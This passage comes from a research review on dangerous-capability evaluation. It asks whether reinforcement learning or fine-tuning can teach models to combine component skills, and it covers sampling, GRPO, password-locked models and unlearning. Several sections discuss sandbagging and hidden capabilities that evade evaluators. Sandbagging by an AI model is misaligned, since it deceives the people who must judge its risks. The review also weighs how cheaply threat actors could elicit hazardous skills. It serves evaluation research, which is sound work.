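Some successes are also due to luck. Random guessing on questions with four possible answers gives a pass@10 of 94%. And a high pass@k is useful to an attacker only if they can tell which attempt worked, which is easy when breaking into a computer but can be hard when the output is a laboratory protocol.

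### Measuring the parts and the whole separately

Qu argued in *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) that the effect of further training on a model that fails at a task depends on two measurements of the model before that training. The first is full-solution support, which is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The second is component coverage, which is how reliably the model performs each component (Qu calls these "primitives") when told which one to use.

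The protocol begins with a correct solution from a source other than the model the training will produce, such as a human expert, a stronger model or a program. The evaluator checks the solution and divides it into ordered steps. If there are several good ways to solve the problem or divide a solution, the evaluator should consider all of them.

To measure full-solution support, the evaluator takes many samples from the model and calculates pass@k for the largest practical k. They also read some of the successful answers to estimate how many came from guessing or invalid reasoning.

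Component coverage needs a separate test for each step. The test supplies the correct result of the previous steps and names the operation to perform, so the model doesn't have to choose it. Coverage is the lowest success rate among the steps:

coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

where qⱼ is the model's success rate on step j. Qu takes the minimum because one unreliable step can block the whole solution. A model that scores 99% on nine steps and 20% on the tenth has an average of 91% but a coverage of only 20%. High coverage still doesn't mean that a model is reliable enough for a long chain, since ten independent steps at 95% give a coverage of 95% and a 60% chance of completing the task.

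Qu then proposes a "handoff curve" to show where a solution breaks down. The evaluator gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. The composition gap is this success rate minus the rate when the model starts from nothing. If a model almost never succeeds alone but usually succeeds when given the first two steps, it probably has trouble getting started.

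Some of the gap arises simply because a shorter task is easier. A model that completes each of ten independent steps 95% of the time would finish the whole task about 60% of the time, or 77% if someone did the first five steps for it, even if it had no trouble choosing steps. The gap is evidence of a problem with combining skills only when it is larger than expected from the success rates on the individual steps. Qu suggests comparing different kinds of help, such as naming the next operation or giving only the current intermediate result, to find out whether the model has trouble choosing steps, performing them or linking them.

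The two measurements, with a threshold for each, place a model in one of three regimes for a given task:

- In the amplification regime, both support and coverage are high. The model already finds complete solutions, and reinforcement learning can make them more frequent.
- In the composition-limited regime, coverage is high but support is low. The model has the parts but rarely or never puts them together.
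- In the acquisition-limited regime, both are low. The model seems to lack at least one component, and probably has to be taught it.

High support with low coverage would mean that a model solves tasks but fails tests of the skills those tasks supposedly require. Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the measurements. The model may use a different method from the one the evaluator had in mind, the component tests may be badly designed, or the model may have memorised answers.

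The model in the running case looks composition-limited, since it passed every component test but failed the whole task. But the evaluators would need to sample the whole task many times to be sure. If one attempt in a few hundred succeeded, the model would belong in the amplification regime under a generous sampling budget, and it wouldn't need any training in how to combine the steps.

### An experiment with two operations

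Qu tested these ideas on a task simple enough to control exactly which skills a model had. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping the tens if the result is above 9. The order of operations affects the result. F followed by G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134, while G followed by F turns it into 78213 and then 82137. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G, and a program checks every intermediate result and the answer.

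Qu made several versions of three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Some versions learned F and G separately and never saw them mixed. Others learned both separately and then received 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences. A further group learned only F, with or without the same mixed examples. Qu tested every version on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only solutions that were correct at every step.

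The versions that learned both operations had almost perfect component coverage. Their results on mixed problems are below, with the figures after reinforcement learning averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Mixed examples | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
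| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 86.8% | 97.1% |

Without mixed examples, all three models could perform F and G almost perfectly on request, yet none solved any mixed problems in 9,600 attempts. By chain arithmetic, they should have succeeded nearly every time. Reinforcement learning then didn't improve the two Qwen models. When every attempt fails and earns zero reward, such training has no better attempt to favour. It also never rewarded a correct component by itself, so the models' skill at the components didn't help.

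Gemma had the same measurements as the Qwen models but improved to 47.6%. Qu went back to the training records and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few lucky successes were apparently enough for the training to build on. If Gemma could solve new problems at the same rate, a test with 150 of them would find no successes about 64% of the time. The evaluation was too small to reliably detect an ability this rare, even though that ability made the difference between no improvement and success on about half the problems.

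This result weakens the case for certifying a model as safe because it never completed a hazardous task in testing. Reinforcement learning can involve far more attempts than an evaluation does, and a handful of successes may be enough for the model to learn the task. Other reinforcement learning studies differ on how often such training takes a model beyond what it could already do.

### What a few hundred examples changed

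A hundred mixed examples were enough to give every model that had learned both operations some success before reinforcement learning, and much more after it. With 300, all three ended above 86%. After 100 examples, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%, so the model could solve many problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. After 300 examples, Qwen3 could already solve most problems in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning mainly made it solve them on the first.

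These are few examples by the standards of AI training, but they contained what the models lacked. Someone who can write 300 correct solutions to a hazardous task already knows how to do it, so they need the model less. The risk is greater if people can get the examples from a stronger model, or if training on harmless combinations carries over, as it partly did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A scaffold that chooses the steps could also make such examples unnecessary.

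Knowing the components mattered too. The versions that had learned only F still had a success rate of zero after 100 mixed examples, even with reinforcement learning. The same 100 examples had brought the versions that knew both operations to between 31% and 98%. With 300 examples, the F-only versions began to solve a few problems, succeeding on at most 0.5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%.

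After 300 mixed examples, those F-only versions could use G correctly inside some complete solutions, but when Qu tested them on G alone, they succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time. Their training had included G only as part of a longer sequence, and the ability seems to have been tied to that setting. Lake and Baroni's networks had the reverse problem, since they could carry out "jump" on its own but not within a longer command.

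By Qu's own classification, these versions would probably count as acquisition-limited before reinforcement learning, with coverage near zero and a pass@64 between 2% and 9%. Yet they improved a good deal without separate training on G. An evaluator who stopped testing after a model failed one essential step could therefore miss that the model can perform that step in context. Component tests can help explain why a model fails a whole task, but failing one is poor evidence that the model can't do the whole task.

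Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that component coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. Every version that improved had some successful attempts to build on, whatever its coverage. Qu also doesn't offer a principled way to set the two thresholds, and taking more samples could change which regime a model near either threshold falls into.

The models were also tiny by current standards, and the task had two known components and an automatic checker. A real hazardous task may have many routes to completion and no agreed list of components. Evaluators who divide it into five broad steps may find that the model fails one and conclude that it lacks a component, while others who divide the same task into fifty narrow steps may find that it passes them all and conclude that it can't combine the components it has.

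## What reinforcement learning adds to skills a model already has

Reinforcement learning did not improve Qu's two Qwen models while they never solved a mixed problem, but it improved them a great deal once they sometimes did. This fits the view that such training only makes a model do more often what it already does occasionally. If so, evaluators can predict what reinforcement learning could do for a model by giving it each problem several hundred times before the training and treating any problem it never solves as out of reach. Several research groups have tested this view since 2025, with conflicting results.

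Most of them used a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives every correct attempt a reward of 1 and every other attempt 0. GRPO then scores each attempt against its own group:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the whole group fails, r equals μ for every attempt, so the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight includes a success only about 0.8% of the time. But each pass through a thousand such problems still produces about eight groups that the model can learn from.

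### Evidence that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. Other researchers had already trained versions of these models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers.

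The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is nearly 100%. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@128 falls to 50%. Researchers call it sharpening when training concentrates a model on solutions it already produced, and in this example sharpening also leaves the model unable to solve the second problem.

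Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of grade-school problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest at least once, and for 24 of those it had written at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that, for two competition problems, a base model gave about as much probability to the trained version's solutions as to the solutions it was most likely to write itself.

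In a separate experiment, a model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its pass@256 gradually fell. Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if training only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, a better method could still improve the model greatly. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at both small and large numbers of attempts.

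These findings show that reinforcement learning often sharpens skills a model already has, but they don't rule out that it sometimes does more. If a base model can solve nearly every problem in a benchmark given 256 attempts, training can add little there. The probability check covered only two problems. Outsiders also don't know everything in the original training data for Llama and Qwen, so they can't tell whether a rare correct solution comes from an ability to combine steps or from memory of something similar. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do, and suggest that letting models interact repeatedly with an environment might help.

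### Teaching f and g but withholding f(g(x))

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose a task that let them control which components a model knew. They wrote 25 functions that transform text, including one that collapses repeated letters and one that puts marks around every letter, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They showed Llama 3.1 8B the definitions, collected its correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers without the definitions. The model then had to recall what each function did from its name alone.

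The second stage used nested problems such as func_15(func_16('abc')), where the model must apply the inner function first and pass the result to the outer one. The researchers rewarded only the final answer. They kept some functions out of this stage and tested the model on combinations of them, so it couldn't succeed by remembering particular pairs. The table shows accuracy on these new combinations.

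| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The version trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. If errors were independent and nesting caused no extra errors, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs. It ignored or misread the nesting in most of its failures on three functions. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining failures came from applying a single function incorrectly. Its accuracy on four functions rose from 1% to 15%, though it had trained on no more than two at a time.

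On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, it widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. So the model's results over a thousand attempts before training were a poor guide to what it could do afterward. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues' result came largely from testing models on tasks they could already solve given enough attempts.

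The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number Countdown problems. Reinforcement learning on single text functions raised this to about 20%, and on combined text functions to 35%, though neither included Countdown problems. A model that had learned to combine text functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. In the running case, training a model to combine harmless operations might therefore help it combine hazardous ones, but only if it already has the hazardous component skills.

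The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can create composition from scratch, because the model could already solve many two-function problems before that training if it had enough attempts. GRPO therefore had correct answers to reward. Llama had probably also seen plenty of nested functions in its original training. The first stage of fine-tuning used only single functions, which may have taught the model to stop after one. Some of the later improvement might therefore come from undoing that effect.

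### A model whose whole training is known

To avoid this uncertainty, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves, consisting of strings of letters and applications of rules for rewriting them. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". They first trained the model on long chains of single rewrites, some of which lengthened the string while others shortened it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a string to a particular letter.

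The model had to write each solution in at most 256 tokens, which wasn't enough to apply one rule at a time on the harder problems, so it needed shortcuts. For example, since "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a", the model could go directly from "bae" to "a". It could also apply two unrelated rules at once.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. Training first made single rewrites more reliable. Valid shortcuts started to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and outnumbered single rewrites by about round 12,500. An evaluator who tried a short training run and saw no shortcuts would have underestimated the model.

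Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked faster at first but soon stopped helping. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with some simple arithmetic. Suppose n of the G attempts in a group succeed, and a certain move appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the method, GRPO makes the move more common if

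k⁺/n > k⁻/(G − n)

and less common if the inequality goes the other way. Say two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. It is in 50% of the successes but 83% of the failures, so GRPO discourages it. Fine-tuning on successes ignores the failures and copies the invalid shortcut along with the rest of the successful attempt.

The token limit affects how much we can conclude from this result. The harder problems used the same rules as the easy ones, but their ordinary solutions were too long to fit. With more tokens, the original model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. It lacked the capability when limited to 1,024 attempts and 256 tokens, and it gained a procedure that uses fewer tokens.

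Models developed shortcuts earlier and used them more if their original training data contained several shortening steps in a row. A model that saw about as many shortening steps, but more scattered, did much worse. Two models with similar amounts of practice at a component could therefore respond very differently to reinforcement learning.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it to remove one element at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough to finish this way within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. In 7 of the 9 circuits where the researchers tested for it, the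 model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

### What the model needs to practise first

Other experiments have found much less improvement. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, describes training models with reinforcement learning on pairs of skills, but not on problems that required both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in nearly every case, models that had mastered both failed on problems that required them together. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills. They give the same explanation for why their own model failed after practising only single functions.

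Rewarding combinations is not always enough either. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic in an invented notation. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. Both versions saw both kinds of problem, but only one also saw problems with two linked parts, where the answer to the first part went into the second. The researchers then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, although it had the separate skills.

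Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues, whose model saw no worked examples of combined functions before reinforcement learning.

In another of their experiments, reinforcement learning helped most when models already knew two methods and had to learn when to use each. They fine-tuned some models to work forwards through the operations, some to work backwards, and some to use either method at random. Forward reasoning suits problems that ask for the result, and backward reasoning suits those that ask for the starting number. On problems longer than any in the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the forward-only models' scores from 57.0% to 58.3% and the backward-only models' from 24.5% to 50.8%. The models that knew both methods went from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because they learned within about 40 training steps which method to use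 for each problem.

This matters for the running case, where the original model might start in the wrong place. Reinforcement learning could fix that habit quickly if the model sometimes starts in the right place, but if it never does, the training has no correct starts to reinforce.

### Whole tasks and separate steps

Combined tasks also differ in how their steps depend on each other. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* draws each task as a graph, with arrows from each step to the steps that need its result, and distinguishes three levels:

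- In a single-skill chain, the model repeats one operation, such as inserting numbers into a list. Its main difficulty is staying accurate for long enough.
- In a multi-skill chain, it mixes operations, such as insertions and deletions, and also has to switch between them.
- In a branch-merge graph, it splits the task into parts, works on each separately, and later combines the results. It has to keep track of results from much earlier, and sometimes choose which of several available steps to do next.

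The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on single operations and another for the same number of steps on whole tasks. Practice on single operations helped a little with single-skill chains and hardly at all with multi-skill chains. On branch-merge tasks, the first copy was almost perfect at the separate operations, but its score on whole tasks soon fell to nearly zero as the tasks got longer. The second copy improved on whole tasks at all three levels and was usually about as good as the first at single operations, though it still did much worse on branch-merge tasks as they got longer.

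This asymmetry has a mathematical explanation. If a mistake in the first step always ruins a task, a model that completes 90% of tasks must get at least 90% of first steps right. But even perfect scores on component tests don't guarantee success on the whole task. In a branch-merge task, several steps may be ready at once, and the model has to pick one. Component tests specify the step, so they don't measure how the model would choose.

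The argument about first steps assumes that a model performs a step equally well alone and at the start of a longer task. Qu's results show that this can be false, since some models used an operation correctly within a sequence but almost never when asked for it alone. The copy of Qwen3 that practised whole tasks had less to transfer, because it was already fairly good at many of the separate operations.

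In a small trial closer to practical use, the same model learned to turn people's requests into calls to software tools. Training on single-call requests didn't carry over well to requests that needed several calls, but training on requests that needed several calls worked for both.

Even when a model learns to combine operations, some arrangements are easier for it than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed models as they learned Countdown and drew each solution as a tree. An expression like (a + b) × (c + d) splits its operations evenly and makes a shallow, balanced tree, while one like a − (b × (c + d)) makes a deep tree that leans to the right.

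The models learned the shallow, balanced shapes first. They also handled larger sets of numbers and some tree shapes that weren't in their training, but they remained unreliable on right-leaning trees, even compared with other trees of the same depth. One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right has to write "a −" before it has worked out the longer part that follows. Evaluators testing whether a model can combine five steps should therefore try more than one arrangement of them.

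### Can better components be enough?

Wang and colleagues also trained models only on single steps, as in the experiments that failed, but got a more positive result. They define two groups of problems by how often a model solves them. Problems in the "Null Set" have a success rate below about 2.3%. They chose this figure because when a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, we can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 3/128. Problems in the "Feasible Set" have a success rate of at least 12.5%, or one in eight.

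They use the same chain arithmetic to explain how a problem moves from one region to the other. If training raises a model's success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, its success rate on the whole chain rises from about 0.24% to 16.8%. The problem moves from the first region to the second even though the model has learned nothing about how to link the steps.

To test this, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion weights on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that required two to five operations. After training, 22.6% of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts moved into the Feasible Set, where the average success rate was about 60%. A model's success on a whole problem correlated strongly with the product of its success rates on the steps. But Llama and Gemma got worse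 at some operations they had been good at.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, though heavy sampling can easily produce a success when the success rate is 0.24%. At that rate, a model has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the base model could already solve the problem. The two groups could therefore describe the same change differently, one as a new capability and the other as sharpening.

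### Which findings still conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how well the models could solve the test problems before training. Yue and colleagues mostly used problems that the starting model could already solve within a few hundred attempts, and they saw sharpening. Yuan and colleagues and Abdulsalam and colleagues included problems on which the starting model almost always failed, and they found that the trained model did better. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns in one model, depending on how many functions the problem involved. I therefore see no real contradiction between these results, but they do show that a few hundred failures before training don't prove that a model can't learn a task.

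The results of Yuan and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues probably differ for a similar reason. The Llama model trained on two-function problems, many of which it could already solve occasionally, before moving to longer ones. The Qwen model without two-part examples started with problems that had three to five parts. If it never solved any, GRPO had no correct answers to reward. Giving that model two-part problems during reinforcement learning, without worked solutions, would show whether it needs examples or just easier problems to start with.

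Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can produce new methods, as do Abdulsalam and colleagues. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw it only select and refine old ones, but they trained for at most 1,000 steps, and their models were under no pressure to find shorter solutions. In the string-rewriting experiment, shortcuts were the only way to solve the harder problems, and they took thousands of rounds to spread.

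The results on practising single steps are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues found that it made some longer problems solvable, but it did little for longer tasks in the other three studies that tried it. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues used problems that resemble single-skill chains of at most five operations, and many of their models began with weak components. Where a model is already almost perfect at each operation, as in the branch-merge tasks, more practice on single operations can't help much. Even in Wang and colleagues' study, more than three quarters of the longer problems in question did not become reliably solvable.

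But this doesn't explain why the Llama model solved under a quarter of the pairs when it applied single functions correctly 90% of the time. The problem showed which function to apply first, so multiplying the success rates should have predicted the result about as well as it did in the algebra. The earlier fine-tuning on single functions may have caused the failure, but none of these experiments tests that.

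### When an evaluator has tested only the components

An evaluator who knows only that a model passes every component test can't tell whether reinforcement learning would make it complete the whole task within a few dozen training steps, after thousands of rounds, or never. Testing short combinations would help narrow this down. In the experiments on text functions and invented arithmetic, the models that went on to longer chains had first had some success with two-part combinations, or had seen examples of them. A model that can already link two or three steps of a hazardous task is more concerning than one with the same component scores that can't link any.

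Sampling the whole task many times is also useful, but repeated failure is weak evidence, as Qu's Gemma model showed. In the experiments on lists and trees, a training run of only 30 steps included 19,200 attempts, far more than most evaluators would make at a single hazardous task. For a high-stakes decision, the evaluator could train the model with reinforcement learning on the combined task, or on a harmless task with the same structure, and see how quickly it improves.

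To do the same, a threat actor would need the ability to train the model, a supply of practice problems, and an automatic way to recognise success. Computing power may not be an obstacle for small models, since each of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs took two to three hours on one to four graphics processors. Practice problems may not be scarce either. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a way to make harder problems for reinforcement learning by joining existing ones whose answers a program can check. Developers who use such methods to improve a product also give their models practice at combining steps, even if nobody has hazardous tasks in mind.

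Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and most of it from synthetic tasks with known steps and a program that checks the answer. Hazardous tasks are messier, and a laboratory procedure can take weeks to show whether it worked, which makes this kind of training much harder. But the largest models have seen far more examples of people combining skills than a model with 1.5 billion weights has, so they are probably less likely to start with no successes at all, which is when reinforcement learning most often failed. The small models that never learned to combine their skills are therefore weak evidence that large models would fail too.

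## When supervised fine-tuning reveals a skill and when it teaches one

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on a model's own occasional successes, because the people who prepare the examples supply the correct solutions. A model that has failed every attempt at a hazardous task might complete it after training on a handful of worked examples. The examples may have taught it to combine the steps, or they may only have got it to use an ability it already had.

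Evaluators often judge whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it by how much training the model needed. If ten examples were enough, they infer that the model already had the skill, since ten examples seem too few to teach anything difficult. If the model needed millions of words of specialist text, they infer that it learned something new. To test this inference, researchers need models whose hidden skills they know in advance.

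### Hiding a skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in models. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, even though the same weights could still produce the better answers. They then fine-tuned these password-locked models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

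Greenblatt and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with about 7 billion weights, using four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a page of code and is easier to memorise.

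The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Some came from Llama 7B, which was worse at the tasks than the locked models were with the password. Locked models trained on these demonstrations did better than Llama but often stayed well below their own hidden ability, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3's biology and cyber abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which may have led Anthropic to underestimate the model in the same way.

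When a model has a skill in working order, a few good examples usually bring it out. But needing many examples doesn't show that the skill is new. In the same experiments, models that could already answer the exam questions when given the password needed a few hundred examples to answer without it, about as many as Qu's small models needed to learn a combination they had never produced.

### Recovering skills the examples didn't cover

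Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked another, which is stronger evidence that it was revealing skills. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 512 demonstrations from only one of them. Its performance on the other also recovered. Worked mathematics problems don't teach programming, so the programming skill must have been there already. The same thing happened when each subject had its own password, although those models were less thoroughly locked before fine-tuning. On the exam questions, the unlocking spread better for some subjects than for others.

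The likely explanation is that the model had learned one general habit of answering badly, which a few good answers in any subject were enough to break. Some locks were weak enough that even bad answers partly undid them. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on the weak model's answers slightly improved its accuracy, though those answers could hardly have taught it the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for only a small part of the recovery they saw with good demonstrations.

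Evaluators could apply the same idea to the model in the running case by fine-tuning it on harmless tasks that require combining steps, then checking whether it completes the hazardous one. If it does, it can't have copied the hazardous plan from the examples. But it might have learned a general skill of combining things from them, as Zhao and colleagues believe happened in their experiments with short texts.

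### When nobody can write the demonstrations

For some hazardous tasks, evaluators may not have anyone who can write a good solution, especially if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the available experts. They may still be able to recognize success and reward it. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes this way, provided that the model's weak answers were sometimes correct.

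In mathematics, the locked model recovered much less of its skill when it had been imitating a 1-billion-weight model that was very bad at the subject, because it found too few correct solutions for the training to reward. When the researchers had a model imitate random output instead, reinforcement learning had almost no correct answers to reward. These models could do the tasks if given the password, but they failed to improve for the same reason as Qu's models that had never combined their two operations. An evaluator who saw only the failed training couldn't tell the two cases apart.

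### Why a locked skill is an easy case

The researchers had trained the locked models to perform well whenever they received the password, which is a simple trigger. A real model's reasons for failing may be more complicated, and the better behavior may be further from what it normally does. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this worry with small models trained from scratch to apply chains of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still only a small number.

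Later researchers have had the same concern about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team of investigators examined ten specially prepared models. Training helped bring out hidden abilities, but the paper warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do during the test. Ten models and one team are too few to show how often such methods would work in general.

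A password-locked model also differs from the running case because it has already learned to do the whole task, whereas a model that passes a test of every step may never have put the steps together. Even if the second model also needs only one demonstration, we can't assume that the demonstration reveals an existing skill, as it does in the password-locked model.

### Knowledge that training suppressed and knowledge the model never had

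Comparisons are cleaner for knowledge than for skill, because researchers can control whether a model ever reads about a subject. They can also use further training, called unlearning, to try to remove knowledge the model already has.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to try to remove biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B that could also help someone make a weapon. They measured the results with a multiple-choice test of harmless but related facts. The original model scored 70%, and unlearning reduced this to between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

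But fine-tuning quickly restored the knowledge. Within 16 steps, each a single update to the weights, the researchers recovered more than 30 percentage points for every method that left the model useful for other things. For six of the eight methods, one step recovered more than 25 points. One method mostly prevented this recovery, but it also damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

They also found that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of how much knowledge prompting attacks could recover. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompting attacks. When AISI's researchers used private attacks that the rest of the team hadn't seen, this held for 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning a model before a test can therefore be useful even if outsiders will never be able to change its weights.

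The fine-tuning text included biology papers, so it might have taught the model some of the knowledge again rather than revealing what was already in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made a model unlearn all of these facts, retrained it on some, and tested it on the rest. Any improvement on the rest had to come mostly from what was still in the weights.

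For facts learned in its original training, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that an untouched model reached after the same retraining. As a check, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays and trained it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing.

The result was different for a model that had recently learned the birthdays through fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods left it with less than 35% of its former accuracy, even after retraining. Recently added knowledge may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, so tests on added facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

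### Models that never read about the subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents that mentioned dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects for 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens). The models still lacked much of the knowledge afterwards. Earlier safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

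The gap between 16 steps and 10,000 seems to support the inference from quantity only weakly, because the two figures come from different models and training runs, and a step can involve more or less text. O'Brien and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They used ordinary encyclopedia text to fine-tune both filtered models and models whose knowledge they had suppressed after training. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The text had little to do with the subject, so it could disrupt the suppression but couldn't teach the filtered models the biology they lacked.

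O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were merely unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice documents, which raised both scores by only about 2 points. They then excluded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%. The experiment therefore compares fairly weak models with fairly small differences in knowledge, and a much larger model might learn the missing material faster.

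Even if a model has to be taught something, teaching it may not be expensive. The longest fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be a bigger obstacle, since the biology test and papers they used belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. They lacked the facts but could still read and use them, so anyone who found the right document could supply what was missing without any training.

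### Measuring information instead of counting examples

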